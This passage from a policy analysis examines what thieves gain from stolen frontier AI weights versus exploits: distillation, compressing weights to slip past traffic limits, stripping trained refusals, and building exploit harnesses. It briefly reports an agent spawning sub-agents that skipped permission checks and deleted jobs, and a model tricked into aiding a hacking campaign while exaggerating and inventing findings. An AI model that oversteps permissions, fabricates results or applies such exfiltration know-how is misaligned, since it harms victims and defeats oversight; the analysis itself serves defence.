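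| 24 | 1.9 | 40.6 | 0.1 | 21.6 |
| Long run | 0 | 43.3 | 0 | 21.6 |

If faster updating cuts the half-life of an exploit from six months to three, one in 16 of the stolen exploits still works after a year, instead of one in four. The holder of a stolen model loses only half of the long-run collection, because each exploit lasts half as long but the model writes just as many. To reduce that collection to 1.9 exploits, the number that the thief with the fixed arsenal has after a year, defenders would have to cut the half-life to about eight days.

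The starting number of exploits makes no difference in the long run. A thief who took both the model and the 30 exploits would also end up with 43, with an advantage only in the first year.

### Where the illustration could mislead

The most doubtful assumption is that the model keeps producing five exploits a month. The pool of flaws may shrink if software companies and other people with models are finding and fixing the same ones. If the model's output halves every year and the half-life of an exploit stays at six months, the collection peaks at about 22 after one year, then falls to about 16 after two and nine after three. The thief with the model still does better than the one with the fixed arsenal, who has less than one exploit left after three years, but the advantage no longer lasts indefinitely.

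Computing costs could also limit the rate. At the ExploitBench price of $1,400 each, five V8 exploits a month would cost about $7,000, which is trivial for an intelligence agency and affordable for many criminals. But that price is for exploiting known flaws with the patch available, on the developer's own computers. Finding zero-days in a well-defended product may cost much more.

Using the same half-life for both thieves is also a simplification, and it probably favours the thief with the fixed set. The owner of stolen exploits can tell vendors exactly what to fix, as the NSA did with EternalBlue. Nobody can report an exploit that a thief's model has not written yet, and a zero-day exploit it has written stays useful until somebody notices an attack or finds the same flaw. But the model's N-day exploits may not last as long as a well-kept secret from an agency's collection, because a fix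 is already available when the model starts work.

The calculation also assumes that exploits fail one at a time, but a new defence like those in Windows 10 can disable many at once. A model that relies on the same few techniques for most of its exploits could lose many of them to one such change. Unlike a fixed set of exploits, the model could then try to find a way around the new defence.

Finally, a count of exploits ignores how much they differ in the damage they can do. EternalBlue alone did more damage than hundreds of ordinary exploits could. *Cyber Superstorms*, an essay on AI and the discovery of vulnerabilities, lists only 15 vulnerabilities or groups of vulnerabilities between 2014 and 2025 that forced defenders across many industries into weeks of emergency work. To make the list, a flaw had to affect very widely used software, and attackers had to be able to use it without a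 password or unusual skill. Most of the 43 exploits in the illustration would not come close to meeting those criteria.

### From an exploit to an operation

An exploit gets an attacker into a machine, but an operation needs much more. NotPetya's makers also needed a way into M.E.Doc's updates, and Coruna's criminal users needed fake finance sites and a way to turn stolen wallets into money.

Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, has argued that AI-found vulnerabilities are a poor guide to the danger. According to *Cyber Superstorms*, he reasons that turning a new exploit into an operation takes much more skill and infrastructure than finding the flaw, and that attackers choose the easiest way to get what they want. The essay adds that of 48,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, only 0.5%, or about 240, appear in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. If attackers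 ignore nearly all the available flaws, a few more each month should not change much.

But the 0.5% has two possible explanations. Attackers may have all the exploits they need, which would support Saxe, or they may lack the skilled labour to write exploits for more of the flaws, which a model would supply. The catalogue doesn't show which is true, and it leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. The essay argues that the gap between finding a flaw and using it is narrowing. It cites a case disclosed by Google's threat analysts, the first on record in which attackers used a zero-day exploit developed by an AI.

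The stronger reply to Saxe is that agents now do more of the other steps too. AISI tests this with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into and take over. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which CAISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. By July the best models were finishing six or seven times out of ten.

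The Last Ones is a fairly easy target. Its designers planted a route for the attacker, nobody defends the network, and a model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its network as having stronger security controls and no planted route. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

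GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network on AISI's test range in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. The models formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, wrote that it had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

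AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them. That makes the test more relevant to stolen weights. The task was also easier than a real attack, because a setup error gave the models too much access at the start and no defenders were watching the network and reacting. A company with a good security team might notice an intruder during those 15 hours, but many companies, including some that NotPetya hit, probably would not.

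Attackers' use of AI so far fits parts of both arguments. In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Officials still saw no matching rise in exploitation at the start of November, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI.

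The NCSC attributed the rise largely to freely available hacking frameworks running on cheap open models or on access from illegal resellers. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new, and the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker lacked. The attackers did choose the easy way, as Saxe would expect. But they used AI for the labour of running operations, which he thought would hold them back, and it made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

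A stolen set of exploits replaces little of the work that human operators do during an intrusion. The Shadow Brokers' toolkit could launch an exploit and install a backdoor, but a person still had to decide where to go next and what to do when something failed. An AI agent can make many of those decisions, although people still have to choose the victims, rent the servers and move the money. An intelligence agency already has trained operators and servers, so it would mainly gain from the new exploits a stolen model could produce. A small criminal group might gain more from an agent that does the operators' work using flaws that are years old.

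## How hard is it to steal a model and run it?

Exploits are easy to steal. Peter Williams, for example, took exploit components from his employer's secure network for about three years. A thief who wants a model can use someone else's access to it, train a second model on its answers, or copy its weights. Only the weights give the thief the whole model, and they are by far the hardest to take.

### Two weeks with Mythos Preview

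A handful of people in a private online forum got into Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release, according to Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's earlier practices, which other hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up. They used the model regularly, though apparently not for cyberattacks. Anthropic had no evidence that the access reached beyond one vendor's systems, according to The Next Web.

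In August, Anthropic gave its own account of what seems to be the same incident in a report on the risks of its models. According to a security blog's summary, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), contractors at data-labelling companies used a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets software call a model. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it and reported that nobody had reached the weights.

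No vendor can disable a leaked exploit in 90 minutes. However, the company took two weeks to notice, and any exploits a group makes in that time still work after the key is disabled, though the group can no longer use the key to make more. At the ExploitBench price of about $1,400 per exploited flaw, a group that spent $10,000 a day on someone else's account could in theory have made 100 exploits in two weeks. In practice, it would have run short of suitable flaws, and a $140,000 bill would probably have attracted attention.

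A back route into a model may also lack the filters on the public one. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in the filters on contractors' traffic. According to rud.is, the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging of anything they would have caught. Anthropic later reviewed the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. The gap affected only the filters for biology, but a thief with a contractor's key could benefit from a similar oversight in the filters against hacking.

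Ordinary customers lose their keys too. Anthropic has seen intruders use a customer's account to attack that customer's own systems, and it caught several of them only by comparing many requests over time. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) covers only the misuse that Anthropic noticed and stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and all but one of the cases involved models less capable than Mythos.

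### Learning from a model's answers

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. It doesn't require a break-in, since anyone with enough accounts can collect answers. Anthropic counts an attempt as successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the copy then does noticeably better on tests of coding, hacking or biology. If each transcript were half a megabyte, 10,000 would take up 5 gigabytes. They leave the company as normal replies to customers, so a limit on outgoing traffic doesn't stop them.

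*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) points out that a distilled copy is usually a good deal worse than the original. This matters more for some tasks than for others. Mythos Preview was so far ahead of the public models on ExploitBench that a moderately worse copy might not produce any browser exploits, but a copy somewhat worse at moving through a badly defended company network would still be useful to a criminal. Distillation also requires a good model to start from and the computing power to train it, which probably restricts serious attempts to AI companies and states.

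Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns that distilled copies of a model are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that foreign labs could supply them to military and intelligence services or release them publicly. Anthropic has a commercial reason to object to distillation, since the copies compete with its products, but the point about safeguards does not depend on that.

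Anthropic tries to make its transcripts less useful for training other models. It shows only summaries of the model's reasoning, and a smaller model rewrites some of the main model's remarks between actions. When Anthropic tested these protections by training models on real transcripts, they clearly reduced the gains in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. By the summer of 2026, the full set of protections covered only one model, Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic described it as "not yet highly robust" against people who deliberately try to get around it.

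### 1.4 terabytes

Companies rarely publish the size of their closed models, so this estimate uses an open one. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). At 4 bits per parameter, a common compact format, it takes up 1.4 terabytes.

The table compares this with a collection of a few dozen exploits, assumed to total 100 megabytes, which is probably an overestimate.

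| Outgoing speed | Model, 1.4 terabytes | Exploits, 100 megabytes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 gigabit a second | 3.1 hours | 0.8 seconds |
| 10 megabits a second | 13 days | 80 seconds |
| 1 megabit a second | 130 days | 13 minutes |
| 0.1 megabits a second | 3.5 years | 2.2 hours |

A thief could copy the model's weights overnight at 1 gigabit a second, but would have to stay hidden for almost two weeks at 10 megabits. Each further cut in speed gives defenders more time to notice. Limiting speed barely delays the theft of exploits, which are 14,000 times smaller. A connection that would take a year to transfer the weights could transfer all of the exploits in less than 40 minutes. An engineer can also remember how a simple exploit works and rewrite it at home.

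*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting models against the most capable states, would enforce the limit in hardware. It would keep the computers that hold the weights in isolated enclaves, and a physical device would cap the data leaving each enclave. The cap would work even if nobody noticed the thief. Legitimate transfers above the limit would have to go on encrypted drives.

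Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the data that has to leave the enclave anyway. It is far from certain that a popular public service would meet this condition. Brown and colleagues assume about 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text, which comes to 3 terabytes a day, more than twice the size of the weights in the example. If one site handled a hundredth of this traffic, the weights would be as large as 47 days of its output.

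This probably explains much of the disagreement among the experts whom RAND (2024), a US research organisation, interviewed about protecting weights. Some considered limits on output extremely useful and only a minor inconvenience, while others thought they would not work and would badly disrupt legitimate use. The case for limits is strongest for a model that a company keeps in one building for its own research, and weakest for one that sends pictures and sound to the public from many data centres.

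A traffic limit also doesn't stop an employee from copying the weights onto a portable drive, which can hold 1.4 terabytes. Laboratories need other controls for that, such as requiring two people to approve any access to the weights.

### How far the weights can shrink

Brown and colleagues investigated how small a thief could make the weights before sending them. Companies commonly shrink their models to a half or a quarter of the original size, but the smaller copy must be ready to run immediately. Thieves can accept much more damage from shrinking because they can repair the stolen model with further training.

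Brown and colleagues shrank an open model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter, instead of the usual 16. After repair training on about 0.01% as much text as the original training used, it scored 54.9% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original model. A model with random weights given the same repair training scored about 26%, no better than guessing, so the ability came from the shrunken weights.

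A model with 7 billion parameters did worse, falling from 70.5% to 61.2% at 2.26 bits per parameter and to 48.5% at 1.52 bits. It had received only a twentieth as much repair training, which may account for the difference. The paper's highest figures, of 100-fold compression or more, rest on weaker evidence. They come largely from Llama 3 70B, an open Meta model whose weights stayed close to the originals at 0.1 bits per parameter. Brown and colleagues did not fully test what that compressed model could still do.

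They also did not test exploit writing, which takes a long series of correct steps. A model could score almost as well as before on a multiple-choice test and still be much worse at writing exploits.

They also estimated how long a theft would take. In their scenario, the thief has already broken into a server that holds a model with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, and can send data out only within the normal traffic to users. The times below use the assumptions most favourable to the thief, including 32-fold compression.

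| What the service sends its users | Original weights | Compressed weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 16 years | 6 months |
| Text and images | 4 months | 4 days |
| Text, images and voice | 6 days | 4 hours |

How much these times matter depends on the chance of detection, which nobody outside the laboratories knows. If defenders had a 1% chance of noticing the theft each day, a thief who needed six months would succeed about 15% of the time, and one who needed four days about 96% of the time. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance each day. At that rate, the six-month thief would succeed more than 80% of the time.

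Storing the model from the earlier example at 1 bit per parameter would cut its transfer time at 10 megabits a second from 13 days to about three. Traffic limits still help, but a company that sets them based on the ordinary size of its weights will overestimate how long a theft would take.

Brown and colleagues tried three defences. Training a model to be harder to compress raised the thief's costs by only 3% to 10%. The second defence kept rearranging the weights so that pieces taken at different times would not fit together, but a thief could undo this. The third was a hidden watermark that records where and when a copy leaked, which helps investigate a theft but does not prevent one. It needed few resources and survived further training, but they did not test it against someone trying to remove it.

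### Which attackers the laboratories can keep out

RAND defined five security levels (SL) for model weights, each by the attackers a system should withstand. It based the levels on interviews with 32 experts and a list of 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery, exploiting flaws in a supplier's software and taking forgotten copies from poorly protected machines.

| Level | Attackers that a system at this level should withstand |
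| --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or attack whatever is easy |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The draft standard for Security Level 5 (SL5) is meant to protect against an operation on the scale of 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible at that time. The group behind the draft hopes that laboratories can reach it by 2028 or 2029.

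Laboratories don't usually announce their security level. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on protecting the most advanced models, the leading companies are broadly at SL3. Lisa Thiergart, the lead author of the draft standard, gave a slightly lower estimate in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. She thought most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4.

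Anthropic has been fairly open about what it cannot stop. ASL-3, its standard for protecting weights, is meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders. Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The August 2026 report also excludes states that use new chains of zero-days, and Anthropic believes no leading developer could currently stop such attacks. The report lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing traffic, two-person approval for access to weights and a list of the only programs allowed to run. The public version omits the caveats on six of the ten.

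Anthropic's internal monitoring also has gaps. An employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletions. The incident did not involve stealing weights, but a thief who deleted nothing might have gone unnoticed on the same machines.

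Anthropic also expects model weights to become harder to protect. It runs models on more and more computers from suppliers whose security varies, and attackers' tools are improving faster than defences. Checks on customers and protections against distillation make it harder to use a model without safeguards, so stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. The incentive to steal them is already strong. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, one of its upcoming models.

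There seems to be no publicly confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights. RAND counted at least one case before mid-2024, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. The two were a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. In both cases the developer had already given copies to outsiders, so nobody had to break into a data centre.

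The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public.

### What the thief needs next

RAND concluded that to use a model, someone who has its weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which is the structure that the weights fit into. A thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights. A new architecture would still need software to run it efficiently across many chips, which good engineers could probably write in weeks.

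The weights have to fit in the fast memory of graphics processors. The Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes, so 1.4 terabytes would fill 18 of them. Running the model takes more memory, so three servers with eight chips each would be a reasonable minimum. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, 24 chips would cost about $52,000 a month. Training a model costs far more. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models.

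A thief who had compressed the weights heavily would first have to repair them with more training. This would be only a tiny fraction of the original training, but it would require more memory than running the model, and people who know how to train very large models.

Individual attempts are cheap. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 NCSC estimate of about £65 for a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company. Mythos Preview's runs on ExploitBench and the takeovers of Zero Energy typically cost a few hundred dollars or less. A thief might pay less than this with well-run hardware, but would pay more if the chips often stood idle. At the ExploitBench price, $52,000 would pay for about 37 exploits a month for known V8 flaws, several times the five a month in the earlier illustration. The thief would probably run out of usable flaws before running out of money.

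Finding new flaws costs more, but not dramatically more. At $3 per processor per hour, AgentFlow's week on 192 processors would have cost about $97,000, or just under $10,000 per browser vulnerability it found. Turning the vulnerabilities into exploits would cost extra.

An adequate harness does not seem hard to build. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign against about thirty organisations and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had built a harness around Anthropic's coding agent and tricked the model into treating the work as defensive testing. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the model did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and that the tools were unsophisticated and mostly open source. Only a few of the attempted intrusions succeeded. People made the main decisions. They also had to check the results, because the model exaggerated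 its findings and sometimes invented them.

So the thief also needs a few engineers to keep the model running, and someone who can recognise a useful exploit and plan an operation around it. Newer models may need less checking than the one in that campaign, but a group without any experienced hackers would probably waste much of what the model produced.

### Who is left out, and for how long

For now, the most capable states can probably steal the weights of a leading model if they make it a priority. They have the staff and could easily get 24 chips. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for advanced AI. That keeps most other states from training such models but would not stop them from running a single stolen copy. This situation will probably last until at least 2028 or 2029, and longer if laboratories decide that SL5 is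 too slow and inconvenient.

Large criminal groups could afford to run a stolen model but would have trouble stealing one from a laboratory that is actually at SL3. If Thiergart's lower estimate is right, some laboratories have not yet reached SL3, and an insider with a grudge or a debt could make up for a group's lack of skill. These groups can already try to gain unauthorized access to a model without stealing it, as the people who reached Mythos Preview did with a contractor's help and some good guesses.

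Most lone hackers and small gangs could not justify the cost of hardware to run 1.4 terabytes of weights, especially when cheap open models are good enough for attacks on old flaws. That barrier may disappear within a year or two, because the cost of a given result is falling quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra's median takeover of Zero Energy cost less than half as much as GPT-6 Astra's. A smaller model with the same skills would also need fewer chips.

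All of this assumes that the thief keeps the weights private, as a spy agency normally would. If someone published them, nobody else would have to steal them. Small groups would not need their own chips, because the illegal resellers who already sell attackers access to models could run the stolen one and rent it out by the hour.

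## What can be changed in a model once it is out?

A thief who has a model's weights can strip out its protections, train it to hack better, or leave the weights alone and build a better harness around them. The developer can do all of this too, but only to its own copies.

### Protections that stay behind

Filters, monitoring and account bans work only where the developer runs the model, so they don't protect a stolen copy or one made from published weights. Z.ai, the Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. At first it offered the model only as a service and reserved the most sensitive exploit features for vetted security partners, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Within weeks it published the weights, and the partner list could not restrict anyone who downloaded them. Axios' *A Chinese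 lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had already acknowledged it would not be able to control how people changed or used the weights.

Trained refusals are copied along with a model's weights, because training stores them in the same numbers as everything else the model has learned. But they are often easy to remove, as AISI found. Some models also have weaker protections to begin with. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai had released its model "without meaningful safeguards", though they work for Anthropic, a competitor.

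A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, so that a thief has nothing to unlock. OpenAI tried this for biology in gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, by filtering out hazardous material and roughly halving the text from several biology datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with a similar model trained on the full data and found no substantial difference on biology tests. Leaving out hacking would probably be harder, since an attacker needs much the same skills as a good programmer, and developers want their models to program well.

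The law hardly covers changes to a model's safeguards. Under European guidelines, a person who alters a model takes on a provider's duties only if the alteration is significant. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) points out that removing safeguards takes too little computing to count as significant. A thief would ignore such rules, but they could matter to someone who legally downloads a model and publishes an altered copy. Gomes adds that closed models have the same weakness if their developers let customers train them further. However, those developers run the training themselves, so they can refuse a job or delete the result.

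### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. A base model comes from the first and largest stage of training, on a huge quantity of text and code. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and work through long tasks. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's announcement: "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3". The results below come from Z.ai, mostly from its model page, *GLM-5.3*.

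| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best closed model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CyberGym | Triggering a known flaw | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Average progress towards a full exploit | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, six hours | Flaws exploited, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 293 |

GLM-5.2 was already good at triggering flaws, so further training improved that skill only a little. It improved exploit writing much more, and GLM-5.3 solved more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks as GLM-5.2.

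GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score of 54.4% is an average of how far the model got, not the share of flaws it fully exploited. When Anthropic ran the test, 50 of 410 attempts ended in a complete exploit, according to Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*. The company noze also warned readers to treat a vendor's own figures with caution, and noted on 18 August that GLM-5.3 was not yet on CyberGym's public leaderboard. But the improvement seems real. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to the headline of 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), and Anthropic measured 4% on a set of tasks where GLM-5.2 had scored zero.

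Z.ai wrote on GLM-5.3's page that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as post-training grew. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an August article in the newsletter The Batch, the company had deliberately included tasks that rewarded the model for finding vulnerabilities, but the model's skill at exploiting them outgrew what the designers intended. Someone who trained a stolen model further only to improve its programming might therefore also make it better at hacking.

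### What the training took

Z.ai has not disclosed the training data, and there seems to be no public figure for the cost or the number of chips. The company used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It needed more practice environments than its developers could build by hand, so AI agents built some of them. A separate agent graded the attempts. In a passage quoted by Constellation Research, Z.ai said it wanted the practice tasks to resemble the jobs that experts actually do, more than programming drills.

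The company was building on earlier work. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an earlier model, has well over a hundred authors and describes a system built to make this kind of training much more efficient. GLM-5.3 came about two months after GLM-5.2. A brief news summary, news.baeke.info's *Z.ai's GLM-5.3* (2026), reports that the scaling-up took one month, which would fit between those releases.

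A state with a good AI laboratory could probably make similar changes to a stolen model. It would already have the engineers and training software, and the theft would save it the cost of the base model. A criminal gang would have only the stolen weights.

Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker somewhere in between, with technical expertise, strong software for reinforcement learning and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to train such a model from scratch. At the $3 per chip per hour assumed earlier, $1 million rents 1,000 chips for about two weeks. The same money would run the stolen 1.4-terabyte model on 24 chips for about 19 months. Running the model would probably be a better use of the money unless the thief had a specific weakness to fix and people who knew how to fix it.

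People who downloaded GLM-5.3 seem to have made a similar choice. Its page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists 37 compressed versions and three that people have trained further. Compression makes a model cheaper to run but adds no skill. The list does not include versions that people keep private, as a criminal or an intelligence agency would.

A thief could use a stolen model that is good at programming to do some of the work of building training environments, an advantage earlier thieves lacked. Z.ai saved labour by having agents build such environments.

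### OpenAI's test in 2025

A year before GLM-5.3, OpenAI reached a more reassuring conclusion about further training. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, Wallace and colleagues used the company's most effective reinforcement learning techniques to make it as good at hacking as they could. They trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles from hacking competitions, then tested it on professional-level challenges they had kept out of training and on five simulated networks.

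The retrained model was still worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, which was well below the company's "High" threshold for cyber risk. The researchers also briefly tried training on worked examples and better scaffolding, and found both "minimally effective". The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model had not reached High. This helped persuade OpenAI to publish the weights.

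Z.ai's result contradicts the 2025 study less than it appears to. OpenAI had already given gpt-oss extensive reinforcement learning on a broad range of tasks, and Wallace and colleagues expected more of it to bring only targeted gains. gpt-oss was also much smaller, with about 120 billion parameters compared with GLM-5.3's 753 billion. And Z.ai was developing its main product, so it had good reason to spend more than the attacker the study imagined. The 2025 finding may well still be right for an attacker with a few million dollars and a model like gpt-oss.

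But a finished model can still have a lot of cyber skill to gain. GLM-5.2 was a fairly poor exploit writer in June, and by mid-August Z.ai had turned the same base model into a good one. To judge how bad a theft would be, a developer therefore has to assess how capable a well-equipped thief could make the model, as OpenAI did, and repeat the assessment as training methods improve.

### What a better harness adds

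A few good engineers can improve a harness without access to the model's training. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness built specifically for writing exploits with open-weight models, in which several agents work on the same problem and share what they learn. The table compares it on ExploitGym with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, which Z.ai used for its own tests.

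| Model | Solved with Claude Code | Solved with DoGNAVY-Exploit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | 39 of 869 | 79 of 225 |
| GLM-5.3 | 130 of 869 | 157 of 485 |

The new harness doubled GLM-5.2's total and added about a fifth to GLM-5.3's. GLM-5.3, the stronger model, scored 130 in an ordinary harness, while GLM-5.2 scored 79 in the new one. This comparison is uncertain because GLM-5.2 attempted only 225 of the tasks with the new harness, so its 79 is a minimum for the whole benchmark. To match GLM-5.3's 130, it would have needed to succeed on 51 of the 644 tasks it did not try, or about 8%, and whether it could have done that depends on how hard those tasks are. The time limits also differed, at eight hours for the new harness and six for Claude Code.

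Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, gives a cleaner comparison because GLM-5.2 had eight hours per task in every harness. The model solved 33 tasks in the benchmark's default harness, 35 in OpenCode, a general coding harness, and 39 in DoGNAVY-Exploit, which uses OpenCode for its individual agents. The four-task gain over OpenCode must come from how the agents work together and the expert knowledge they receive. With 39 of 40 tasks solved, Cybench is too easy to show much more.

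The special harness was also cheap to run. Wang, Guo and colleagues report that GLM-5.2 cost $4.80 per ExploitGym task, compared with about $147 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and produced about 19 successful exploits per $1,000. GPT-5.6 solves many more tasks, but a criminal who will take any working exploit may prefer the cheaper model.

The operator's knowledge of the target also matters. CyberGym has four levels, each giving the agent a different amount of information about the flaw. With the same harness, OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 succeeded 3.45% of the time at the level with the least information and 17.12% at the level with the most, according to noze. An intelligence agency that has studied a network for years could give a stolen model much better information than a gang could.

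Thieves may not have to build harnesses themselves. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects a black market in harnesses and hosting to grow around open-weight models, like those in malware and stolen passwords. Such harnesses would presumably work with stolen weights too. Legitimate companies sell similar systems. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), the security company Aisle claimed in June that its agents were already outperforming Mythos in several tests, although companies tend to choose tests that suit their products.

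### Model or system?

Riegler and colleagues use evidence of this kind to argue that governments are looking at too small a part of the problem. They cite a US export-control directive from June 2026 that suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply. It understood that the directive was a response to a way around the models' safeguards, but said that the flaws found this way were relatively simple and that other public models could find them too. The government lifted the directive on 30 June, after CAISI tested the safeguards.

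Riegler and colleagues think officials restricted only the model, although the evidence officials had was about a model, a prompt and a task working together. They think access restrictions are necessary but insufficient. They want whoever controls the whole system and can foresee what it will do to have a duty to assess it. In their own experiments, that was the builder of the harness, a role for which European AI law has no clear category.

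This would be a sensible rule for companies that sell hacking agents, but it would do little about theft, because the thief or the thief's supplier builds the harness around stolen weights. Laboratories also need to guard their own harnesses, not just their weights. If Wang, Guo and colleagues' figures are any guide, someone with a mediocre model could gain a great deal from a stolen harness.

The model still limits what the system can do. Riegler and colleagues tested a very small model in a harness that included hand-made patterns and prepared exploits, so most of the skill came from the people who had made them. Without those parts, the model identified the right line of code for only two of the nine planted weaknesses. Such a harness can find the kinds of flaw its builders thought of, but it is unlikely to find a new way out of a browser's sandbox.

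Wang, Guo and colleagues suggest why their own harness did better than that. Weaker models may know the relevant facts but fail to use them at the right moment, or keep repeating an approach that does not work. Planning and shared notes can correct both problems if the model has the underlying ability. The leading closed models are still well ahead, having solved 247 and 293 ExploitGym tasks in six hours, against 157 for GLM-5.3 with the special harness. The figure for GLM-5.3 is again a minimum, since it attempted only 485 tasks.

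A good harness can probably make up for a model being one generation behind on many tasks, but for less than that on the hardest ones. A thief who has built a harness can also raise this limit later by putting a better model into it.

### Does a stolen model age?

A model's weights do not degrade, whereas stolen exploits become less useful unless somebody keeps working on them, as Coruna's makers did before their kit spread. A model's knowledge stops at the end of its training, but this is a minor handicap when it can read new source code and security advisories, as Claude did when Calif gave it the FreeBSD advisory.

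A stolen model should get better for a while in the hands of a competent thief, as the thief improves the harness. In the earlier illustration, the thief made five new exploits a month and ended up with about 43 that worked. If a better harness doubled the monthly output, as it doubled GLM-5.2's score, the thief would end up with about 87.

But the thief does not get the developer's next version. Suppose GLM-5.2 had been a closed model and somebody had stolen it in June. By mid-August the stolen model would have solved less than a third as many ExploitGym tasks as the developer's latest one. A thief with a good laboratory might have kept up by training the stolen copy, while others could only have worked on the harness or stolen the new version.

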